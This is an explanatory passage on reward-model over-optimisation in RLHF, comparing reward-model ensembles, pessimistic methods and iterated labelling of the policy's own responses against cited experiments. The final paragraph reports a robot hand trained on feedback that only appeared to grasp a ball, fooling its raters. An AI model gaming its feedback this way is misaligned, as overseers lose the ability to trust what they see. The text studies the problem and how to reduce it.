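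Training and running five reward models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that one model with three separate final layers achieves similar gold scores.

Ensembles cannot detect errors that all their members share. In the first best-of-n example, choosing the best of 1,000 responses with one reward model gives an average true reward of 2.3. Averaging five models with independent errors would raise this to 3.0. If half of the error variance is common to all five, the result is 2.6, and adding more models would barely improve it. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, its policy approaches the best policy for the members' average reward, which includes any bias they share.

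Reward models in an ensemble often share errors. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles generalised better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. But even the separately pretrained ensembles did not eliminate over-optimisation, because some errors appeared in every member. If every member has learned to reward length, for example, a pessimistic method has no disagreement to penalise.

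Pessimism is also a drawback when an unfamiliar response really is better. If C were the best response in the three-response example, a pessimistic policy would still choose A until raters had compared C more often.

### New labels on the policy's own responses

Developers can instead ask raters to compare responses from the current policy. If the policy has learned to produce a kind of response that the reward model overrates, the new comparisons can correct the score. Unlike ensembles and pessimism, this method adds evidence about what people want.

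In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds of this process with a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled them. The researchers then fitted a new reward model and trained the policy again.

After one round, the gold score collapsed when the policy moved far from its starting point, but after four rounds it remained positive even at large distances. Combining the labels from all rounds worked best, partly because there were four times as many. But using only the latest round's labels also prevented the collapse, so where the labels came from mattered as well as how many there were.

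The improvements levelled off after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had predicted diminishing returns. In their formula, splitting the same total distance into k rounds adds βd ln k to the gold score, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. Their calculation assumes that each round continues from the previous policy. Wolf and colleagues, however, got more reliable results by restarting from the original policy each time, because policies that had already over-optimised were hard to repair, even with a better reward model.

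Developers can also choose which comparisons to collect. Zhu and colleagues suggest asking about pairs that differ in ways the existing data cover poorly. This would add labels for responses like C, whose scores a pessimistic method can only lower.

The gold reward model in these experiments is right by definition, but human raters can make the same mistake in every round. Gao, Schulman and Hilton point out that such experiments leave out any difference between raters' labels and what the raters want. They cite a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to look as though it was grasping a ball. Raters who judged new attempts from the same camera angle could have been fooled again.
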